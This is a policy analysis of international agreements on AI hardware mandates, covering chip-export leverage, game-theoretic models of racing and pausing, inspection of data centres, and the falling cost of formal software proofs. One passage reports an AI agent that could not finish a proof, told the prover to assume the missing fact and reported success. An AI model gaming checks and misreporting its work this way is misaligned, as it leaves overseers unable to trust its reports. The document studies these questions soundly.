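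A ban by country could become a heavier penalty over time. If firms come to use AI in designing and making most goods, a ban on everything made with uncertified AI would come close to a ban on all trade with the holdout. Enforcing it would also cost members more, so the holdout might fear the ban more but be less convinced that members would enforce it.

### Why a chip club has something to withhold

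A club can penalize outsiders only by withholding something they want and cannot easily get elsewhere. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made 90 percent of advanced AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands was the only company able to make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest patterns.

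Belfield compares the trade in chips with nuclear trade. Each type of equipment under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three companies. The chip firms built their position over decades at a cost of trillions of dollars, and he does not expect it to change soon.

It is easier to deny a state the means to build a modern chip factory than to deny it finished chips. Building a factory requires every step of the supply chain, so a single supplier that nobody can replace can hold the state back even if all the others are willing to sell. The Netherlands alone could do that with lithography machines. With finished chips, a smuggler needs only one willing seller somewhere along the route. Trager and colleagues note that exporters of sensitive technology already try to stop buyers from shopping around by agreeing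 that none should undercut another's refusal.

President Biden's administration tried to sort countries into groups for chip sales with its AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a few close American allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy no American AI chips, and most other countries fell in between. The rule is the nearest precedent for the clubs in these proposals, but it grouped countries much more by their relations with Washington than by their AI safety laws.

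Belfield says that Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea take part in today's export controls partly because they share American concerns about China and partly because they are allies. These countries may be less willing to turn away friendly customers that have not adopted a safety rule such as a hardware mandate. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent having to adopt one to buy chips. He hopes that governments with strict rules of their own will not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts them.

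### How long the leverage lasts

The ten-state example shows how members' leverage would shrink as other sources of chips appeared. Suppose again that members' chips are worth 16 a round to a state that can get no others. Smuggled chips and chips from rival producers replace part of that value, and the penalty for staying out is the part they don't replace. A state joins if the penalty is at least (*t* − 1)²/2, where *t* is the strictness the agreement requires.

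| Share of the chips' value that a holdout can replace | Penalty for staying out | Strictest rule it will accept | Payoff to each state if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6.7 | 44.4 |
| Half | 8 | 5 | 37.5 |
| Three-quarters | 4 | 3.8 | 31 |
| Seven-eighths | 2 | 3 | 25.5 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |

A club that loses half its leverage can still keep every state in with a moderately strict rule, because each increase in strictness burdens members more than the one before. This holds only if all outsiders have roughly the same alternatives. If one large state can replace nearly all the club's chips and the others can replace none, a rule as strict as the others would accept will lose the large state, whose participation may matter most.

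Chatham House argues that the leverage is already fading. Chip smuggling is reportedly widespread, and traders have allegedly reached China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Chatham House does not estimate how many chips are smuggled into China or how many China makes itself, and the Chinese government's current place in the table would depend largely on those two numbers.

Chatham House mainly argues that developers can make up for missing chips with better methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, which Chatham House attributes to better use of memory and to computer-generated training data. But it accepts that export controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do a lot with limited computing power, but it is little evidence of how much more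 the company would have done with plenty.

As training methods improve, chip denial could go on penalizing a holdout for years after it had stopped protecting members from a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued and the methods reached holdouts, one with a ninth of the chips it needs for a dangerous model today would have enough in two years without getting any more, and one with an eighty-first would have enough in four. This is why their draft also restricts research into better algorithms. But members would gain from the same methods, so a holdout would remain behind them in business and would still lose by staying out.

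American policy may weaken the penalty for staying out sooner than technology does. President Trump's administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect. According to Chatham House, it later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25 percent tariff on them, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. A holdout that can get chips by paying a tariff has no need to accept proof checks, and the government that collects the tariff has some reason to keep that customer outside the agreement.

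US policy had partly tightened again by the end of 2026. The Commerce Department's November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies closes one way of using members' chips without buying them, and congressional leaders had backed the Chip Security Act. These measures preserve the leverage that a club would need, but they target China and diverted chips, and no country can yet escape them by adopting a safety rule.

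China could do the most to erode that leverage, because it is trying to build an independent chip industry and could sell to other holdouts. O'Keefe accepts that China's success would seriously weaken his agreement unless it joined. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, but argues that his agreement would at least give China a way to buy the newest chips, which export controls do not.

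If China joined, smaller holdouts would have no other large chip supplier, so denying them chips would work much better. But China will gain less from an offer of chips as its own improve, so the members' bargaining position is probably strongest early, before proof-checking chips are ready. If both China and the United States were members, denying chips would put much less pressure on either of them than on any other state, so each would need its own reasons to keep the agreement.

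## Why rivals might restrain themselves without penalties

A government might require proof checks even if no other country rewarded it for joining or punished it for refusing. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could do great damage in the country that built it, so a state that let its firms skip the checks would put itself at risk.

A state would gain little from free-riding on other states' checks if the main danger to it came from its own data centres. This argument matters most for the United States and China, which have the least to fear from a chip embargo.

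A government will restrain itself without penalties only if it believes that its own AI is dangerous, not just its rival's. It also has to weigh that danger against what it would gain by building very powerful AI first.

### Is winning a race worth the risk?

Aarne and Petrie set out that choice for two rival blocs in an appendix to their work on flexHEG chips. While both keep an agreement on AI, each gets 1, the value of the present balance of power without the major risks. If one breaks it, the other abandons it as soon as it finds out, and they race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, which leaves both with 0. Otherwise one side wins and gets *V*, and the loser gets 0. The state that broke the agreement wins with probability *w*, so its expected payoff is

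*V* × (1 − *p*) × *w*,

and it does better to keep the agreement if this is less than 1.

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10 percent. Then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and the agreement holds as long as each state puts its chance of winning, *w*, below 1/1.35, or about 74 percent. In the main text they round this limit up to 75 percent, but at that figure cheating is worth 1.0125, slightly more than complying.

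The 10 percent chance of catastrophe is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the respondents were allowing for the possibility that countries would cooperate, and because a war between great powers would also count as a catastrophe. They have less evidence for valuing winning at 1.5. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it had would put it close to 1.

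The value of winning matters much more than the risk of catastrophe. With no such risk, the agreement would still hold as long as the chance of winning was no more than 67 percent, and a 10 percent risk raises that limit by only seven points. The table varies only the value of winning.

| Value of winning | Chance of winning above which cheating pays, if the risk is 10% | Risk needed to deter a cheat with a 75% chance of winning |
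|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | None |
| 1.5 | 74% | 11% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% |
| 3 | 37% | 56% |
| 5 | 22% | 73% |

At a value of 3, each side expects 1.35 from a race that both start level. That is more than the agreement offers, so neither would sign. The claim that a modest fear of catastrophe is enough therefore depends on governments being fairly content with the world as it is.

Aarne and Petrie also state that no head start can make cheating worthwhile if the risk is greater than 1/*V*, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*V*. The two thresholds are equal when winning is worth 2, but not when it is worth 3. In that case, a state certain to win would get 1.8 by cheating at a 40 percent risk, even though that risk is above 1/*V*, or one-third.

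The paper acknowledges that its model treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction, although most governments would rather be conquered by people than wiped out by machines. If defeat were worth 0.3, the limit on the chance of winning would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

#### What quick detection does

A cheat's chance of winning depends mainly on how long it can work in secret. If a state that cheats has a 70 percent chance of winning, it gets 0.945 and its rival gets 0.405, while each gets 0.675 if both start racing together. These values make the game an assurance game. If slower detection raises the cheat's chance to 80 percent, it gets 1.08 and its rival gets 0.27, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Good monitoring can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but in both games a state's best response to a rival that races is to race too.

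The state that is ahead may not want to sign. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it would prefer to race, for an expected payoff of 1.08. The other state expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could offer large concessions to get it to sign.

Detection also affects the choice of hardware. Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report what they are doing with chips that block forbidden work, as proof-checking hardware would. They expect an agreement based on reporting to be more stable, because a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately put all its own chips to work, which keeps the rival's lead small. If the chips enforce the rules and one state secretly finds a way around them, it can race while its rival's chips remain restricted. It might also be able to prevent any change to the rules by withholding its signature.

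Negotiators could let each state lift the restrictions on its own chips after a proven breach, but a state that planned to cheat would want the same option. Chips that refuse forbidden work have an advantage if an agreement breaks down suddenly, because neither side has many unrestricted chips to turn to dangerous uses. They would also be the better choice if a few hours of rule-breaking could decide the race, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

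### How long a rival would have to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out what monitoring would have to achieve. In earlier race models, such as one by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), the danger depends on what each state knows about its rival's abilities and on how decisive victory would be. Gan instead models, month by month, a leading country and a rival six months behind while both pause the development of more capable AI. A pause is different from a hardware mandate, but a secret breach threatens both kinds of agreement in the same way.

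Gan supposes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the future another 4, which the two would split evenly if both paused or both advanced. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

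| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though a country that advances alone doubles the risk to itself. That risk would have to be much higher for fear of its own AI to be enough to restrain a country. With the other numbers unchanged, a country would prefer to pause along with its rival if advancing alone carried a catastrophe risk above 34 percent.

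#### The price of deterrence

Since fear is not enough in this example, the countries pay for monitoring. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month, and let each country pay 27*m*. A finding is useful only within the response window, *w*, the time a country has to answer a rival's secret breach before the breach becomes decisive. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). The other country then starts advancing again, and both get 1.0. A cheat that they miss gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as this gamble if

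2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × *e*^(−*mw*), which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

A country will also refuse to sign if monitoring costs it more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Under his Proposition 4, countries with different payoffs can cooperate if the monitoring needed to deter the more tempted country costs no more than either country gains.

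A follower that began a secret programme at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, twice its six-month lag. In Gan's calibration, about 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks to nothing as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and catches up in less time, even though the gap in abilities hasn't changed.

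| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window passes the critical length at month 18.9, though that date changes in Gan's other cases.

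| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, under inspection | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

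Halving the cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 arises only because the pause is due to end at month 36, leaving a cheat too little time to catch up. Doubling the cost lengthens the window to 13.79 months, more than the leader has even on the first day. A follower with equal computing power would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so near equals would need cheap monitoring to begin a pause at all.

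A hardware mandate could make the agreement last longer or shorter. Chips that check proofs might make monitoring cheaper, which would extend the agreement considerably. But a state that had to unlock its own chips before it could respond would lose time, and in Gan's example a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

#### What the dates depend on

Gan presents the numbers as illustrations. He says that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank as computing power grew, the limit could fall to month 12.4.

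In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as losing. In his own calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Cheating would be decisive only if the temporary lead were valuable in itself.

Even when the conditions hold, both countries could sign, pay for the monitoring and then race, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Deterrence also only has to make cheating a bad bet, so a cheat could still succeed. On the first day, monitoring just sufficient to deter cheating would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. Reducing the cheat's chance of success below 10 percent would require 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Legislators who had to approve the treaty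 might find that hard to accept.

#### When fear weakens the threat

If states restrain themselves because racing is dangerous, they may also be reluctant to race in response to cheating. In Gan's example, a country that catches its rival cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so its threat to restart is credible. If the risk of catastrophe when both race were above 53 percent, the country would rather wait. The game would then be chicken, and a rival could cheat without expecting the other country to restart.

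Greater danger gives rivals a stronger reason to sign an agreement but a weaker reason to punish cheating. When Gan uses the much greater dangers that his model of AI development implies, a race carries an 80 percent risk and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3 percent. At first, the leader would not restart the race even if it caught the follower cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can work from then until month 10.4. In a version where a race carries only a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts no more than a few days.

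### Known and unknown danger points

A catastrophe with a known trigger avoids the problem of empty threats because no government has to carry out the punishment. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." Although Barrett's other models produced such small coalitions, Barrett found that treaties can achieve full cooperation when countries know where the danger point is and badly want to stay clear of it.

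In the ten-state example, suppose everyone knows that a catastrophe will follow unless total strictness reaches 40, and each state adopts a strictness of 4. Each state's payoff is then 40 − 8 = 32. A state that cut its strictness to 1 would lower the total to 37 and get 36.5 minus its loss from the catastrophe. If that loss is more than 4.5, the state will not cut. Without the threat of catastrophe, a club would need a penalty of 4.5 to prevent the cut.

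Each state still has to trust the others to take part. If each expects the others to keep their strictness at 1, none will tighten its rules, because one state would need a strictness of 31 to reach the total alone.

The arrangement can break down when the danger point is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 30 to 50, so the average is still 40, and that each state would lose 20 in a catastrophe. One unit of strictness now changes the chance of catastrophe by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 1 to each state. A state that cuts its strictness from 4 to 2 saves 6 in costs but loses 2 in ordinary safety and 2 in added risk, for a net gain of 2. If all ten states do this, total strictness falls to 20 and the catastrophe is certain.

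A little uncertainty does less harm. If the danger point were somewhere between 37 and 43, the states could agree to reach 43, and none would gain by cutting back. With these numbers, a state would gain by cutting back if the range were wider than about six units.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea with people in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In experiments of this kind, each player has some money and decides how much to pay toward cutting imaginary emissions, and everyone loses heavily if the group pays too little to keep emissions below a danger point. When players knew the danger point, groups almost always avoided it. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference, but uncertainty about where the danger point lay caused cooperation to collapse. They then varied the amount of uncertainty about the danger point in *On the Sensitivity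 of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and the players' behaviour did change sharply around that level.

According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players who face an uncertain danger point cooperate more than players who face none, though often not enough to avoid the catastrophe.

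Nobody knows how much unchecked computing would cause an AI catastrophe, or whether there is a single danger point, and experts disagree widely about the odds. The players in most of these experiments at least knew the range in which the danger point lay. If governments behave like the players, evidence about where the danger begins would help a hardware mandate more than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe could be.

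### What inspectors would learn

Monitoring uses resources in Gan's game, but he leaves out the possibility that inspection itself endangers the country that allows it. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) gives this danger as the main reason states almost never agree to limit their weapons.

In one model of arms control, one state could arm secretly and another could monitor it. Monitoring has to be transparent enough that the first state expects to be caught if it arms. It also has to be secure, meaning that what inspectors learn must not give the monitoring state a reason to attack or build weapons of its own. More openness improves transparency but may reduce security. If security falls quickly as openness rises, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the states cannot make a deal even though both would benefit from one.

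Coe and Vaynman prove that without that conflict, the two states can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Sufficiently intrusive inspectors would spot any breach early, and the state would lose nothing by admitting them. They regard the money spent on inspectors as usually negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. If they are right, Gan's clock would run much more slowly than his example suggests, because cheap monitoring would sustain the agreement. The limit would then be how much each country could safely reveal, which his model does not measure.

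#### The historical evidence

Their clearest case is Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

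Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to verify that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted because inspections would have exposed weaknesses in its own forces. The great powers still limited large warships without inspectors, as they could count the ships by spying. During the Cold War, most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered weapons that each could monitor by itself. The two accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought these would reveal little beyond compliance.

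Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Because they chose the cases, that share does not show how often the same problem defeats agreements elsewhere. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible. States that had relied on an informal understanding may turn it into a written agreement with light monitoring, while states that expect deception may risk an agreement with intensive inspection.

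#### Inspecting data centres

Coe and Vaynman's reasons for expecting trouble fit AI well. Inspections have to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to distinguish from civilian equipment, and they are more dangerous to the inspected state when it keeps other secrets in the same place. The same AI chips can run a shopping service or help design a weapon, and a data centre may hold military work and commercially valuable models alongside the programs that inspectors came to check.

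According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. To find out what the chips were being used for, they might rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Developers can spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones.

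Some methods would reveal less. Engineers could limit the data entering and leaving a group of chips so that the group could answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the machines but not to the code. Scher and Thiergart think most of the technical methods need years of research, but they are still hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments would find this substitution the hardest to accept, and states would need it most in the early years of an agreement.

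Proof-checking hardware would keep the programs private, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the chips were genuine and that no other powerful chips were in use. They would probably have to enter military sites to do this, and a government might refuse even if all its programs passed the checks.

### States outside the rivalry

The models of Aarne and Petrie, Gan, and Coe and Vaynman include only two countries, but a hardware mandate would have to survive in a world with many more. If the United States and China restrained themselves, many other states could free-ride without causing much danger, since they have neither the chips nor the expertise to build advanced AI.

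A third state with a serious AI programme would be more dangerous. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to overtake a leader that pauses alone. If the United States and China paused together while a third country six months behind them kept going, it would overtake them in roughly the same time. That is shorter than the 18.9 months for which they could keep the agreement between themselves.

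They could slow the third country down. Halving the growth of a follower's research capacity, which is roughly equivalent to restricting its chips, extends the leader's longest safe pause to 13.4 months. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower extends it to 15.2 months. So secrecy about research methods might add about three months and chip restrictions about six weeks. Gan does not model the cost of either policy or consider whether governments could carry it out.

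A smaller state may also be more tempted to race. If it has a tenth of the world's resources and values resources in proportion to their amount, winning everything would be worth ten times what it has now. By Aarne and Petrie's formula, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, racing is then worthwhile for such a state if it has more than an 11 percent chance of winning. Few states have that chance while the leaders are racing, but more might if the leaders stopped.

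Some governments with no wish to win the AI race would let foreign firms run unchecked programs on their territory for a fee. A catastrophe could harm them as much as anyone else, but each might reasonably think that hosting a few more data centres would barely change the odds of one, and it would keep all the revenue.

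## What a holdout gains from an uncertified industry

A state that stays outside a hardware mandate can profit by renting space to foreign data centres. It also saves the cost of the checks, its firms may win customers from firms in member states, and it may get new AI capabilities sooner. It has to weigh these gains against the penalties members impose, the benefits they withhold, and the extra danger from unchecked AI on its own territory.

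### The joining condition

| Gains from staying out | Losses from staying out |
|---|---|
| *C*: compliance costs saved | *P*: penalties from members |
| *B*: business drawn from members | *M*: members-only benefits it misses |
| *E*: earlier access to new AI capabilities | *D*: added danger to itself |
| *T*: better terms it can win by waiting | |

A self-interested state joins if

*C* + *B* + *E* + *T* ≤ *P* + *M* + *D*.

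Each term measures only the yearly difference that this state's own decision makes. *D* therefore covers only the danger to the state's own people that its own checks would remove. In the ten-state example with a target strictness of 5, *C* is 12 and *D* is 4, so the penalty is 8, as before.

Suppose a state would save 10 a year by staying out and its firms would capture 8 in new business. Each year it exports 40 worth of AI goods and services to members, and 600 worth of goods and services of all kinds. If the other terms are zero, members need a penalty that costs the state 18. That is 45 percent of the value of its AI exports but 3 percent of the value of all its exports, which is why Nordhaus wanted a uniform tariff for his climate club.

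Those percentages are losses of income, and a 3 percent tariff may not reduce income by 3 percent. If foreign sellers absorb half of a tariff by cutting their prices, members would need a rate of about 6 percent, before counting any lost sales. A ban on AI goods also costs the state less than the 40 in sales it would lose, because its workers and machines can do other work. If that work earns 60 percent as much, a total ban costs 16, and no penalty on AI goods alone would be enough.

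The parts can also overlap. Suppose 5 of the 8 in new business came from selling AI services to members. An import ban would eliminate that gain as well, so the rest of the penalty would have to cover only 13.

The condition also treats the state as a single decision-maker. The AI firms and data-centre owners would collect most of the 18, while a uniform tariff would fall on makers of steel and furniture. A government that listens mainly to its AI firms might stay out even when doing so hurts the country as a whole, although the other exporters would have good reason to lobby for joining.

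### What proofs cost

Until recently, *C* would have been so large that few governments would have considered a mandate. The standard example is seL4, a kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Its developers proved that 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 20 person-years and produced roughly 200,000 lines of proof material. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that a single step in some kinds of proof can take an expert hours or even days.

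AI companies revise their software constantly, and changing a verified program can mean redoing its proofs. Donaldson (2026) recounts in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that the seL4 team needed about a person-year to redo the proofs after adding one feature. He also quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who doubted that anyone would spend years verifying a program that was going to change.

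Donaldson spent twelve years mainly on formal proof before moving to random testing, which found real bugs in very large programs. He thinks the best AI models of late 2025 were a large advance in finding proofs.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
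| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proofs and supporting material | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Work | About 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |
| Redoing the proofs after a change | About a person-year for one new feature | Median of 35 minutes of agent time |

Even working full time, the two researchers would have spent little more than half a person-year over the 102 days. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions and also rented several cloud machines. These expenses exclude their salaries, and the flat-rate subscriptions may not cover the AI company's computing costs.

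The two projects are not equivalent. Most of the changes to xv6 were small and moved addresses around in the compiled program, and the slowest update, which altered the specification, took 12.2 hours. The xv6 proofs also cover only safety properties, such as the kernel never crashing. They do not show that one program cannot read another's data, which a rule about credentials might well require.

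The researchers also typed about 160,000 words of instructions and designed the overall plan themselves. Agents working with less guidance do well on small programs and badly on large ones. *SeVerus* (2026) withheld parts of existing proofs and asked three agents to rebuild them. On three small projects, two of the agents rebuilt everything. On a larger project with 153 supporting steps, those two proved 47 and 42. On the largest, with 655, they succeeded only when they were given almost the whole proof. *SeVerus* tested only a sample of the tasks, so these counts are minimums.

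The cost of proving theorems about software is still falling. *RAIN* (2026) found that general coding agents already do very well on a standard set of these theorems, and that a specialised agent can prove the same ones for much less money.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026) describes how AI agents at the German security firm secunet wrote and verified a collection of encryption and communication software. For one encryption scheme, the agents needed about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer would have needed about six weeks. That is a fortyfold reduction in human time, or about twentyfold after counting the time spent reviewing work and preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

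#### What the cheaper proofs leave out

For most of Philipp's modules, the agents proved only that the program would never crash or read memory it shouldn't. In one of them, an agent put two pieces of data in the wrong order while deriving an encryption key. Every proof passed because no rule covered the order, and the mistake showed up only when the program failed to communicate with an existing one. Another time, an agent that could not finish a proof told the prover to assume the missing fact and reported success. A mandate's checker would have to reject proofs that rest on such assumptions.

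States can share the cost of writing the rules because one good rule serves every member, but each program needs its own proof. A holdout therefore saves less by staying out when proofs are cheap, except on programs for which nobody can find a proof.

Large AI models may often be in that position. Donaldson and his colleagues are now trying to verify the software that runs language models for customers. They picked this target partly because the specification is clear, since the software should compute exactly the known mathematical function that produces the model's next piece of text. Such a proof would help against tampering, but it would not show that the model's answers were safe. A holdout would save little by skipping proofs that the software is correct, and might gain a great deal by skipping proofs that the answers are safe.

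The cost also depends on access to the best AI. Donaldson points out that only people who can use state-of-the-art models get the savings. If members denied those models to outsiders, compliance would be expensive for a state until it joined.

### What the chips cost

Nobody has built the hardware, so its overhead hasn't been measured. Ansari reports a design for on-chip meters that would take up less than 1 percent of the area of Nvidia's H100. But a meter only counts operations, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much the flexHEG guarantee processor would slow a chip down.

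In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess that AI developers would regard a cost increase of 1 or 2 percent as a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulation required it, and 20 percent with support from the highest level. In their companion work on international security, Aarne and Petrie use a rise from 5 to 10 percent to illustrate the cost of fitting each chip with duplicate components from rival blocs.

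The table applies such figures to the example, assuming that the state spends 200 a year on AI chips and that the hardware is its only compliance cost. The state still gains 8 in new business.

| Extra cost of the chips | Saved by staying out | Penalty needed, as a share of AI exports | Penalty needed, as a share of all exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 25% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 10 | 45% | 3% |
| 10% | 20 | 70% | 4.7% |
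| 20% | 40 | 120% | 8% |

At 20 percent, even the loss of every AI sale to members would not be enough.

Costs would be highest in the early years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. Until then, members would have to replace older chips early, add parts to them, or exempt them. They could, for example, swap the card that connects each machine to the network for a secure version, but an attacker might find that easier to remove than built-in hardware.

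A holdout avoids this expense and can join once the new chips are standard. Some states may therefore want to join late, though not to stay out for good.

### Customers, firms and old chips

In climate policy, economists measure leakage as the rise in outsiders' emissions divided by the cut that members make. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford compared estimates from a range of economic models in *The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (2012). In these models, when a group of industrial countries cuts its emissions, increases elsewhere offset between 5 and 19 percent of the cut, with an average of 12 percent.

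Studies of what firms did have reached mixed results. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 percent more embodied carbon (the carbon emitted in making goods) from countries without targets. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage. But governments gave manufacturers many of their permits for free, so the result may not apply to a rule that firms have to pay for in full.

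For the holdout to gain 8 in new business at the models' average leakage rate, members' AI firms would have to lose about 67, and everything that leaked would have to go to this one state. That seems possible only if the checks are expensive or the holdout is a major AI power.

AI companies could move to a holdout country faster than cement or steel makers could. They can copy a model to another country in hours and serve customers from a data centre there without shipping anything heavy. But they would need a large local supply of chips and electricity, and members of the agreement may control the chips.

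Leakage can also happen without any firm moving, as when fuel prices fall. If members replaced their unchecked chips, the old ones could flood the second-hand market and make unchecked computing cheaper for outsiders. Aarne and Petrie suggest a census of existing chips, followed by a recall of some of them to add the guarantee hardware. A mandate would probably need similar measures from the start.

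Some work might move to exempt machines inside member states. Aarne and Petrie expect that governments could exempt consumer graphics chips, though they say Nvidia's best gaming chips are not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre chips. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice anyone collecting enough consumer chips to matter.

### A head start

Proof checks delay some programs by hours and others indefinitely. Checking the whole xv6 verification project took about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. A data centre could do this once for each version of a program and let its chips rely on the result, so a holdout that skipped the check would save very little time. If nobody can prove that a program meets the rule, a holdout can run it while members cannot, for as long as it remains unproven.

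The value of the lead depends on how quickly members find a permitted program that does the same job. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took about three months on average to match the best models. In 2024, using different measures, it had estimated the gap at about a year. If each month of lead is worth 2 a year to the holdout in the example, a three-month lead raises the penalty needed from 18 to 24, which is 60 percent of its AI exports or 4 percent of all its exports. A twelve-month lead raises the penalty to 42, which is more than its AI exports are worth but only 7 percent of all its exports.

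Those lags come from a world without a mandate. They would be longer if a mandate blocked the methods that members needed to catch up.

Most possible holdouts are behind the leaders and would use an uncertified industry to catch up. In Gan's calibration, a follower's progress comes mostly from the leader's ideas, so such a holdout gains less if members slow down, because it has less to copy.

Published proofs can help a follower find new ones. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, trained a small model on about 200,000 explained steps from the existing seL4 proofs. The model can run on local machines, and it proved 51.67 percent of 660 seL4 theorems not used in its training. The best earlier result on seL4, with the much larger GPT-4, was 27.06 percent on a different set of 340 theorems. If members published their proofs, late joiners could use them to comply with less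 work.

### Better terms

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that a state might ask for when bargaining for better terms. Under a balance of power guarantee, leading states would limit how far ahead they could get. Under a sovereignty guarantee, they could keep advancing but would agree not to build certain capabilities that threatened other states, such as technology that could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

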